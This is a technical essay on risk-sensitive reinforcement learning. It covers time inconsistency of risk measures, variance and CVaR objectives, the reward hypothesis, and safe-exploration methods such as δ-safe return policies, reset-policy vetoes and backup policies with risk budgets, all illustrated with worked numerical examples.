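Suppose an agent maximises static exponential utility with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and knows that it will choose between a sure 5 and a coin flip for 11 or 0 at step t. Its risk parameter for that step is λγ^t. At step 10 the parameter is 0.0349 and the flip is worth 4.98 to the agent, so it plans to take the sure 5. At step 11 the parameter is 0.0314 and the flip is worth 5.03, so it plans to flip.

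If the agent makes a new plan at step 11 with λ = 0.1, the flip is now worth 4.06, so the agent takes the sure 5. It does this even though it has learned nothing new.

If the agent faces the same choice at every step, its plan is to take the sure 5 for the first eleven steps and flip the coin at every step after that. An agent that replans at each step starts this plan over every time, so it never flips. Measured from step 0, the original plan has a certainty equivalent of 50.79, while the actual behaviour has one of 50. The difference looks small because of discounting, but from step 11 onwards the agent gives up half a point of average reward at every step.

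This is called time inconsistency. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, describe it as judging one prospect riskier than another today while knowing that the judgement will be reversed tomorrow, whatever happens. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, state the condition that rules it out. If two reward streams are identical up to some later time, and the first is at least as good from then on, the first must also be at least as good now.

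A trader could exploit the reversal. If the agent is due a sure 5 at step 17, it will give up 0.04 points today to swap the 5 for the flip. At step 17 it will give up as much as 0.94 points to swap back. It then has the sure 5 it started with, minus the points it gave up in both trades.

The inconsistency comes from resetting λ to 0.1. An agent that replans at step 11 with λγ¹¹ keeps its original plan, so whether a plan is consistent depends on the risk measure the agent uses later. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows how much depends on that choice. For a wide class of risk measures, and any policy that no other policy beats uniformly, it constructs later measures that make the policy time consistent. These measures evaluate later decisions only on outcomes where the given policy does at least as well as the alternative,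 so time consistency by itself is weak evidence that a policy is good.

Consistent preferences don't guarantee a consistent plan either. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) distinguishes the two and notes that consistent preferences imply a consistent plan only when the best policy is unique. Suppose an agent cares only about the worst case, and a coin toss gives it either 0 or a choice between 5 and 10. Before the toss, the worst case is 0 whatever the agent plans, so a plan to choose 5 counts as optimal. But if the toss gives it the choice, only 10 is optimal.

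### Declining a free point

A variance penalty produces a stranger reversal. In the two-stage example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, where a random first reward of 0 or 1 precedes a free choice of 0 or 1, two plans matter:

- Always taking the 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance ¼, and scores 1.5 − κ/4.
- Taking the 1 only after a first reward of 0 gives a total of exactly 1 and scores 1.

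For κ above 2, the second plan is better, and no other plan, randomised or not, beats it. Under this plan, an agent that wins the first point declines the second, although it could take it without loss or risk. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn more generally that such a decision maker may seek losses to keep the variance small after unexpectedly large early rewards.

If the agent replans after winning the first point, it chooses a sure 1 over a sure 0. At κ = 3, this lowers the score, measured from the start, from 1 to 0.75. But the total is never lower than under the original plan, and half the time it is a point higher, so almost any owner would prefer the agent that replans.

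In the full example, the agent can also end the run at the start with a reward of 0. If it continues, an agent without memory can score at most 1.5 − κ/4. At κ = 7 this is −0.25, so the agent ends the run at the start, even though continuing would have given it a reward of at least 1.

Holding back is right for some tasks. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a process that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants a lot of material but also wants all the parts to be alike. If the first pass lays down more than usual, the second should lay down less. The variance penalty fits this task because too much material is a defect, whereas a delivery robot that has delivered more parcels than usual has no such reason to leave one behind.

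### Ruin for 48.6 points a step

The nested objective prevents plan reversals, but it still puts a price on disaster. In the two-state example by Thoppe and colleagues, the agent with θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 refused to take a 1% chance of a permanent loss worth 100 for 1 point a step. If the risky action instead pays R, it is worth

R − 9 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰) = R − 48.6

compared with 0 for playing safe. At R = 50, the agent takes the risk, and because the state is the same at the next step, it takes the risk again. After 100 steps it has fallen into the bad state with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

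This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent with λ = 0.1 never accepts a 1% chance of losing 46 points or more, however large the prize. Here the agent receives the reward first, even if it then falls, so the reward offsets part of the loss. A loss of 100 at the next step counts as 90 now, and a reward of 48.6 reduces it to 41.4, which is 46 discounted by one step.

The price rises with the chance of ruin, but slowly:

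| Chance of ruin per step | Price if risk-neutral | Price at θ = 0.1 | Chance of ruin within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 48.6 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 69.3 | 65% |
| 50% | 45 | 83.8 | 99.9% |

This very cautious agent will risk its future on a coin toss for 84 points a step. Increasing θ can't raise this threshold above 90 points, because beyond that even the worst outcome of the risky action is better than the safe action.

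If −10 per step accurately measures how bad the bad state is, the agent is right to accept, since the reward from two steps makes up for the damage. The failure occurs when the −10 stands for a wrecked machine or an injured person and the designer chose it only because it was large compared with a reward of 1. Doubling the penalty raises the reward needed to justify the 1% risk to 139, which again looks prohibitive, but a bonus of 150 would exceed it. A limit on the failure probability itself would not change with the rewards.

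### Sticking to the first plan

The simplest response to time inconsistency is not to replan. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that static risk measures provide "precommitment" strategies, which are optimal if the agent commits to them at the start. Under the definition in *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), an irreversible decision is time consistent because the agent has no alternative left to prefer. That article notes that the definition does not ensure that today's decisions will make us happy in the future.

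For many learned policies this reply is enough. A neural network with frozen weights carries out one plan. If its inputs include the time step and whatever else the plan depends on, it will flip the coin at step 11 as intended, and no trader can change that. The inconsistency then affects how someone might judge the policy halfway through, but not what the policy does. It matters in practice when a controller re-solves the problem at every step with the original λ, or when the designer retrains the agent partway through a long task.

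An agent committed to a plan follows it whether the plan is good or bad. In the original two-state example, the best static plan played safe for 38 steps and then took the risky action until it ended in ruin, while an agent that restarted its calculation stayed safe. In both this case and that of the declined point, a sensible owner would prefer the agent that revised its plan. A reversal shows that the objective has produced two conflicting judgements, but not which one is wrong.

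An agent that can't commit to a plan can at least foresee when it would abandon one. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) treats the agent at each step as a separate player who makes the best choice given what the later players will do. It argues that a consistent plan is the rational choice when commitment devices are missing or useless, and gives the example of an agent that learns online while acting for a human. In the coin example, an agent that plans this way expects to refuse the flip at step 17, so it won't give up 0.04 points for it today.

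Foresight can lead an agent to give up a sure reward, though. In the two-stage example, the equilibrium agent accounts for the fact that it will take the second point, so at κ = 7 it does not start. A committed agent would start and collect the sure 1.

### Putting the plan into the state

Adding information to the state lets an agent replan without reversing its earlier plan. For discounted exponential utility, the agent must store the current risk parameter, λγ^t. For a variance penalty, it must store the reward so far and the mean return it was aiming for.

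This fixes the inconsistency but does not change the objective. With perfect records, the agent in the two-stage example declines the free point every time.

For conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of runs, researchers have recorded either the reward so far, as before, or a risk level. The risk level is the share of runs through the current state that belong to the worst α of all runs. It always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than an accumulated reward of unknown size. In 2015, Chow and colleagues built a dynamic program on the risk level and claimed that it finds the best policy if the grid is fine enough. Several later methods relied on this result.

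Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed that the claim was wrong in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, using a counterexample with one decision and α = 50%. The agent starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₂ it receives a reward of 10. In s₁ it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 40% and 100 otherwise.

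- With the sure 0, the worst half of runs are those through s₁, and they average 0.
- With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10. They average −14.

The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the dynamic program returns 4. It searches for the least favourable way to divide the worst half between the two states, and lets the agent choose its best action for each division. The least favourable division puts 60% of the worst half in s₁, where the gamble and the sure 0 are both worth 0 at that risk level, and 40% in s₂, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. But the agent has to act first, and its action determines which runs are the worst. A finer grid doesn't fix the error, because the program would still choose the action after the division.

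Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute the failure to risk levels that are inconsistent with the actions taken at them. We can check this against the program's table for s₁, which lists the sure 0 for risk levels below 60% and the gamble for levels above that.

No risk level at s₁ is consistent with the action it leads to. If the agent takes the sure 0, all runs through s₁ are in the worst half, so the risk level there should be 100%. But at 100%, the better action in the table is to gamble. If the agent gambles, only the 40% of those runs that lose 50 are in the worst half, so the risk level should be 40%, where the better action is to take the sure 0.

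They also prove that the program's value is never below the true value, so its errors are always optimistic, which is dangerous in a method meant for safety. Hau and colleagues had shown that the value is exact for a policy that ignores the risk level, which may explain why the mistake went unnoticed for eight years. They list affected work on motion planning for automated vehicles and an extension by Rigter and coauthors to agents that are unsure which MDP they are in.

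The approach was also attractive because one table was supposed to serve every initial α. Godbout and Durand rule this out with an MDP in which the best action in a certain state differs for α = 25%, 50% and 75%, although all three values lead to the same risk level of 50% there, so a single table entry would have to contain three different actions. They advise training a separate policy for each degree of caution the designer wants.

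Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition does work for value-at-risk, the return at a chosen quantile. Their results do not affect methods that track accumulated reward. But for entropic value-at-risk, the lower bound that Moldovan and Abbeel maximised, an earlier decomposition was wrong even for evaluating a fixed policy.

### When every step is pessimistic

A nested objective prevents reversals because the agent plans today using the same judgement it will apply tomorrow. Rigter notes that some optimal policy then depends only on the current state. In the coin example, the nested agent with θ = 0.1 plans to refuse the flip at every step and does so.

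The drawback is that the resulting number is hard to interpret. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) makes this criticism of nested measures and gives interpretability as the main appeal of static ones. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) calls nested measures short-sighted and hard to estimate, and argues that people care more about the risk of the whole process. Managers told Iancu and colleagues that nested measures might be "overly conservative", because each step takes an extreme case of what is already an extreme case.

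Suppose each of ten steps carries an independent 10% chance of losing 1 point. In the worst tenth of runs, the agent loses 2.85 points on average, so the static value at α = 10% is −2.85. The nested value is calculated from the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, which is always the loss, so it equals −10. This treats a loss at every step as certain, although its probability is one in ten billion.

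Nesting does not always err towards caution, as Iancu and colleagues stress. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent loses 10 for certain or faces a 1% chance of losing 100. At α = 10%, both branches are worth −10, and so is the nested value at the start. But the worst 10% of all runs consists of the 0.5% that lose 100 and another 9.5% that lose 10, for an average of −14.5. The nested objective understates the risk by almost a third because the loss of 100 is too rare within its own branch to dominate the average there.

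Exponential utility is better behaved in this respect, since its nested value is never above the static one. Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the gap for a fixed policy, with the same parameter θ in both objectives and rewards between 0 and 1, by

θγ / (8(1 − γ²)(1 − γ)²)

At θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 5.9, while the return cannot exceed 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 6,200, far above the maximum return of 100, so it is uninformative. This worst-case bound grows roughly with the cube of the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

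Coherent risk measures scale with the stakes and never penalise diversification. Shapiro and Li report that, among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, only the mean and the worst case are both static and nested. Undiscounted exponential utility is also both static and nested, but it isn't coherent because it doesn't scale with the stakes.

### Can one number express the goal?

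Behind these examples is an older dispute about whether a single reward signal can express any goal at all. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that it can. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what one has to accept for the hypothesis to be true. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories. The first four of their axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

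- completeness, so that the agent can compare any two prospects;
- transitivity, so that preferences never run in a circle;
- independence, so that diluting two prospects with the same third one never changes their order;
- continuity, so that if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already yield a reward, but one that may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Putting the same step t in front of two prospects must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The five axioms hold exactly when some utility u of histories satisfies

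u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

with a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) that depend only on the step.

If rewards are non-negative and undiscounted, the exponential utility u = 1 − exp(−λG), where G is the total reward, satisfies a Bellman equation with a discount that varies with the reward. Each original reward r becomes 1 − exp(−λr), with a discount of exp(−λr). At λ = 0.1, a reward of 5 becomes 0.39, and all later rewards are multiplied by 0.61. A risk-neutral agent with these rewards and discounts behaves exactly like a cautious agent with exponential utility. The theorem by Skalse and Abate does not rule this out, because it assumes a constant discount factor.

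The plan reversal violates the fifth axiom. Putting eleven uneventful steps before the sure 5 and the coin flip reverses the agent's preference between them, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. The declined point also violates the axiom, because a first reward of 1 makes the agent prefer 0 to 1. Bowling and colleagues discuss practically the same example and say that augmenting the state overcomes the problem.

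That is true of the example, but the variance penalty also violates independence. With κ = 0.02, the agent preferred the sure 5 to the flip, but no longer did once each option had an even chance of being replaced by a reward of 40. Storing the reward so far does not restore independence. It only lets the designer write a reward that produces the right policy in one environment, with a target mean that has to change for the next.

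An agent can accept ruin in exchange for 48.6 points a step without breaking any of these axioms. If it prefers a large reward to no reward, and no reward to ruin, continuity implies that it must accept some chance of ruin to get the large reward. An agent that refuses any chance of ruin, whatever the reward, has to violate continuity, for instance by ranking safety strictly above everything else. It would then give up its whole task to lower the chance of ruin from two in a billion to one in a billion.

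A limit on the failure probability avoids that absurdity but violates the independence axiom. If the limit is 1%, the agent must refuse an action with a 2% chance of failure, but it may take the same action if a fair coin first decides whether the opportunity arises, because the overall chance of failure is then 1%. Bowling and colleagues conclude from examples like this that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal.

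One can equally conclude that the notion is too narrow. A manufacturer with a yearly limit on accidents can reasonably let half its robots take twice the risk while the other half stand idle. The risk that is acceptable in one half then rightly depends on what happens in the other.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) starts from policies instead of histories and proves that, for some tasks and environments, no reward on the given states expresses the task. It also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. In one of its examples, the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in two states, regardless of which action is taken in which state. Bowling and colleagues reply that this preference, too, violates their fifth axiom.

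The two papers therefore differ less in their mathematics than in what counts as a goal. The algorithms may be more useful than the axioms for designing a cautious agent, because the designer usually knows which behaviour is unacceptable long before knowing how heavily to penalise it.

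## Exploring under a risk-averse objective or with a separate safety check

A risk-averse objective does not protect an agent from dangers it has not yet encountered. In the two-state example, the risky action gives a reward of 1 and has a 1% chance of leading to a permanent loss. Suppose an agent with exponential utility must learn this by Q-learning. Until the loss occurs, every risky step gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the normal state. Because the agent has seen no variation in outcomes, λ has no effect, and the estimated value of the risky action climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 whether λ is 0.001 or 1. The estimated value of playing safe for one step is only 9, so the agent takes the risk. The loss occurs after 100 risky steps on average, and because it is permanent, only another agent can use what was learned from it.

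Starting all the estimates very low does not solve the problem, because the agent then keeps choosing the first tolerable action it finds and never learns whether the others are better.

### Too cautious to find the safe path

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how caution can stop an agent from learning. Their agents solve a constrained MDP, in which every step has a cost as well as a reward:

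maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

If the MDP is small and known, a linear program finds the best policy. Learning algorithms usually maximise the reward minus μ times the cost, raising the multiplier μ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. μ is a weight on the cost, like the weight κ on the variance, but the designer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds μ.

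The test was a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path crosses a square where a guard stands in 10% or 15% of episodes. Crossing costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 otherwise, while the long path always costs 4. A limit of 5 on the average cost allows the short path, which averages 3.8 or 4.7. McCarthy and colleagues instead applied the limit to the average over the worst 5% of episodes. By that measure the short path costs 20, so only the long path is allowed. They trained each agent ten times for 500,000 steps.

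| Agent | Found long path (guard 15%) | Average steps | Found long path (guard 10%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Risk-averse baseline | 60% | 308,000 | 30% | 425,000 |
| ORAC | 100% | 230,000 | 80% | 263,000 |

The agent with a limit on average cost took the short path every time, as expected. When the risk-averse baseline failed, it took neither path. An agent that never reaches the goal loses about 32 points, but it incurs no cost, so it stays within the limit. McCarthy and colleagues think the baseline overestimated the cost of the long path, and an agent that avoids a path cannot correct that estimate.

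ORAC collects data with a separate exploratory policy. It trains several estimates of reward and cost and, where they disagree, favours actions whose reward could plausibly be high and whose cost could plausibly be low. The cost estimate still averages over the worst outcomes, so the agent remains cautious about randomness even while it is optimistic about what it hasn't yet learned.

ORAC's advantage is reliability more than speed. The step counts treat each failed run as 500,000 steps, so with the guard at 15%, the baseline's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. McCarthy and colleagues also acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration, because it aims for a policy that is safe once training is over. Its optimism is useful in a maze where a mistake loses 20 points, but it would be a bad way to explore where a mistake could be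 fatal.

### A utility over beliefs

An agent can account for dangers it has not yet seen if it applies its risk measure to its uncertainty about the MDP as well as to the randomness within it. The agent includes its belief about the MDP in the state and updates that belief as it observes transitions, so it can plan for what it might learn. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises the conditional value-at-risk of the return in this larger MDP, and *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea with utility functions.

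The untested lever from the introduction shows how well this can work. The lever pays 11 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with even odds, and the alternative is a sure 5 in each of ten rounds. For an agent with λ = 0.1:

- If a bad lever is harmless, trying it leads to a total of 110 or 45. The certainty equivalent is 51.9, which is more than the sure 50, so the agent pulls.
- If a bad lever destroys the agent, the total is 110 or 0. The certainty equivalent is 6.9, so the agent leaves the lever alone.

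The same λ therefore allows a cheap experiment and prevents a deadly one, provided that the agent already suspects that levers can kill.

However, the agent refuses to pull once it thinks a bad lever has more than about a 0.24% chance of being lethal. It then gets no evidence about the lever, so its suspicion never goes away. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) finds that risk aversion over beliefs tends to underestimate the true value of a policy. The error grows with the degree of aversion and shrinks with more data, but the agent only gets data about what it tries. By contrast, *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) shows that a risk-seeking utility over beliefs makes exploration efficient. A single parameter for the agent's attitude to ignorance therefore has to trade safety against learning.

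A mentor can supply the knowledge that the agent's prior lacks. Cohen and colleagues prove that agents that explore everything end up destroyed or incapacitated, and they propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. It is not guaranteed to outperform the mentor, although it did outperform a weak one in a simple test.

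### Able to return with probability delta

Safe exploration can also mean restricting which policies the agent may try, whatever its objective. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, base the restriction on the ability to return. Someone may recall the agent at any step, and it must then be able to get back to its home state s₀. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

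E[ P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ

where T is the time of the recall and S_T is the agent's state at that time. The expectation covers the recall time, the randomness of the run and the agent's uncertainty about its MDP. A helicopter that explores with δ = 0.99 can land safely with a probability of at least 99% whenever its operator ends the flight.

The agent only has to be able to return to s₀, so it can stay away indefinitely. Because s₀ is a complete state, whether an action is irreversible depends on what the state includes. A robot that breaks a vase and drives home has violated the condition if the state includes the vase, but not if it includes only the robot's position.

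Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions.

Safety is a property of the whole policy, so forbidding dangerous states or actions is not enough. In one example, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other repeats an action in that state until it falls into a trap. Similarly, if an action has a 1% chance of a permanent fall, an agent can still return with probability 99% after taking it once, but with probability 37% after taking it 100 times.

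The δ-safe condition also requires one return policy for the agent's whole belief, rather than a separate policy for each possible environment. Suppose the agent knows that a route home runs through either an upper or a lower passage, but not which, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. Each possible environment has a safe return policy, but no single policy is safe in both, so it is not enough for a way back to exist.

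Finally, the agent cannot just average its possible environments. Suppose it can jump into a pit and thinks there is an 80% chance that the walls are low enough to climb. If they are too high, every attempt to climb out will fail. In the averaged environment, each attempt succeeds with probability 80%, independently of the others, so the agent can keep trying until it gets out. The averaged model therefore gives a 100% chance of return instead of the correct 80%.

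### A stricter condition that the agent can check

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition. They average the environments and subtract a correction for the uncertainty of each transition. If a move either always works or never does, and the probability that it always works is p, the correction is 2p(1 − p) per attempt.

In the pit, the correction is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The agent needs 1.25 attempts on average in the averaged environment, so the total correction is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. This underestimates the true chance of 0.8, which is the safe direction for an error. In one of the paper's grid worlds, which has the same odds, the agent accordingly made the move only when δ was 0.6 or less.

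The agent then plans in two stages:

1. It finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance of getting home from each state. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. It finds the exploration policy with the highest reward, including bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places, subject to an average chance of return of at least δ. This is a constrained MDP, which a linear program can solve.

The agent repeats both stages after every step, as it learns more about its surroundings. But each time, the published algorithm also resets home to the current state, so δ applies to each plan and not to the whole expedition. If 50 successive plans each carried a 2% risk, the chance of getting through all of them would be 36%.

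Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily get trapped in a crater. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its map.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
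|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that checked its safety in the averaged environment without the correction did just as badly, even at δ = 0.98. So a safety constraint can improve exploration where there are many traps, but this method needs a lot of prior knowledge. The rover started with a satellite map and could measure heights at a distance, so it could recognise a crater before entering it.

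### A reset policy with a veto

Planning with an explicit belief over MDPs takes too much computation for most robots. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with a second learned value function. The agent learns a task policy to earn the task reward and a reset policy to return to its starting situation. If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, its value Q_reset(s, a) is the probability of getting back after taking action a in state s.

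Before each step, the agent checks the action that the task policy proposes. If

Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

it does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy repeatedly fails to get back, a person has to intervene with a "hard reset".

In a small gridworld, the agent needed 78% fewer hard resets with a threshold of 0.4 than with a threshold of 0, and it took no longer to solve the task. On a simulated arm that pushes a puck, the method eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets, but learned somewhat more slowly. On a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more reward, because it spent less time in places it could not leave. These were early results, all from simulation.

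Two further experiments showed how much the agent's performance depends on the quality of Q_reset, which it normally estimated with a group of 20 networks. With only one network on the pushing task, the agent failed to learn and still needed many hard resets. In the gridworld, Eysenbach and colleagues also compared rules for combining the estimates. When a single low estimate was enough to veto an action, the agent stopped exploring at high values of Q_min. It explored efficiently only when a veto required all the estimates to be low. A separate check can therefore be so cautious that it keeps the agent from learning, as a risk-averse objective can.

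The check is also applied to each action separately, which Moldovan and Abbeel had shown to be insufficient. An action with a 99% chance of return always passes a 40% threshold, even if the agent repeats it so often that the total risk becomes large.

### Why one reward cannot express the ability to return

Skalse and Abate prove in their Theorem 3 that no reward function can express the ability to return in all environments, so the simpler approach of writing this ability into the reward and training a single policy does not work in general. An ordinary reward depends only on what the agent does, and they call tasks like this one "modal" because they depend on what the agent could do.

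Suppose two environments have the same states and actions, and in both the agent can wait at home or enter a cave and wait there. The cave door stays open in one environment and locks behind the agent in the other. The designer wants the agent to wait in the cave if it can leave again, and otherwise at home. A policy of waiting at home forever produces the same run in both environments, and so does a policy of entering the cave and waiting there forever, because the agent never tries to leave the cave. Any ordinary reward function must therefore rank the two policies the same way in both environments, but the designer wants opposite rankings.

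The theorem also states that a suitable reward function exists for any single environment. For the cave with the locking door, the designer can penalise entering. Skalse and Abate consider this little help, because the designer would have to list every state from which the agent cannot return, and a learning agent is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped. Leave no Trace avoids the problem by learning Q_reset in the environment itself. The reward for the reset policy is the same in every environment, but the learned values differ between the two caves.

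A limit on cost is similar. Skalse and Abate prove that, even in a single environment, no single reward function ranks all policies as a constrained objective does, apart from trivial exceptions such as a limit that every policy meets. With the right multiplier μ, reward minus μ times cost can still make the best permitted policy optimal. But it may rank a high-reward policy that breaks the limit above a lower-reward policy that keeps it, which matters if the algorithm stops before it reaches the optimum.

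### Backup policies with a risk budget

More recent methods keep the division between a task policy and a safety policy but differ in what they know at the start.

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) check the risk of each action over the next few steps. The agent estimates the mean and variance of this risk from its beliefs about transitions, then uses Cantelli's inequality to calculate an upper bound. Suppose two actions each have an estimated 5% risk, one based on the equivalent of 20 observations and the other on 2,000. At 90% confidence, the bound is about 19% for the first and 6.5% for the second, so the agent can reject the less familiar action. The method assumes that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe without entering them.

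Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, first train a safety policy in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless. The agent then learns to reach various goals, and the safety policy takes over when its estimates indicate danger. In a pole-balancing task, the agent made 0 to 27 mistakes per run in this second phase, far fewer than with ordinary training. But it reached only 70% of its goals, compared with 98% with ordinary training, partly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the edge. With a simulated drone, the agent made at most 7 mistakes, and its success rate was almost the same as with ordinary training.

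SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts from a policy that is safe but overcautious. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the cautious policy takes over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof requires a starting policy that is safe in every environment the agent considers plausible, and a model whose error bars contain the truth.

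SOOPER was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, it earned about twice the reward of its starting policy and kept within the cost limit throughout. A real-world test is stronger evidence than a simulated one, but the limit applies to the average cost, so it does not bound the probability of a single serious crash.

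*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) deals with risks that add up over time. It trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. At step t, the task policy may take an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below ε_t. The limits ε₀, ε₁, … add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts.

Recovery RL, an earlier method, estimates the safety of an action as if the task policy will continue afterward. It may therefore reject a harmless step because the task policy would do something unsafe later. RECREG would allow the step and intervene later if necessary.

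Their safety theorem needs a small correction because it omits the backup policy's initial risk. Suppose ε, the total risk allowed, is 10%, spread evenly over ten steps. If the first step carries an unavoidable 9% risk and the task policy then takes the full 1% allowed at each of the other nine, the total risk is about 17%. Subtracting the initial risk from ε fixes this.

### What separation costs

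The designer has to choose a threshold for the safety check, and a good value for one task can be bad for another. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set the threshold on the number of steps the safety policy would need to reach a safe region. In pole balancing, switching at 30 steps prevented all mistakes but kept the agent from reaching many goals, while switching at 70 let it reach more goals but caused many mistakes. The best compromise was to switch to the safety policy at 70 and back to the task policy at 30. On the drone, a gap between the two thresholds made the agent less stable, and equal thresholds were safest.

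A risk budget has a clearer meaning but can restrict the agent more than necessary. If a total risk of 5% is spread evenly over 100 steps, the agent must refuse any action with a risk above 0.05%, even a 1% risk that it would take only once. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a version that subtracts only the immediate risk from the budget at each step and carries the rest forward.

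The safety estimate is also least reliable at the beginning, when the agent needs it most. RECREG can guarantee safety from the first step only if it knows the transition probabilities. If it has to estimate them, the guarantee requires a minimum number of visits to every state-action pair, which grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² S

where H is the number of steps within which a danger shows itself, ε′ the permitted error in the risk, and S the number of states. For H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and S = 100, that is about 100 million visits to each pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. The pairs include the dangerous ones, so the agent would have to take the very actions that the check is supposed to prevent. The main experiments measured safety over the last 100 training episodes, so they do not show how safe the agent was early on.

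If an unreliable check allows a dangerous action that earns a high reward, the task policy may keep proposing that action after the check has improved. RECREG counters this by giving every rejected action a value of 0, which works only if rewards are never negative. A robot that loses a point per step would learn to propose forbidden actions, because 0 would be higher than the value of almost any allowed action. *Guardian* (2025) avoids this problem with negative rewards by leaving forbidden actions out when it calculates the value of the next state.

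Finally, the designer has to train and test two policies. In the work of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, the safety policy for pole balancing took 2 million steps to train, four times as many as the exploration phase that followed. The number of mistakes during exploration also varied widely with how that training turned out. One safety policy allowed none in any of its three exploration runs, while the worst allowed more than 25 in a run. In every failure on this task, the safety policy had taken control, but too late. In a typical case, its value estimates disagreed sharply just before the mistake, which suggests that it had seen too few similar situations in training. Since the safety policy does not depend on the goal, the designer can test it on its own from many starting states and look for such disagreement before using it with a learner.
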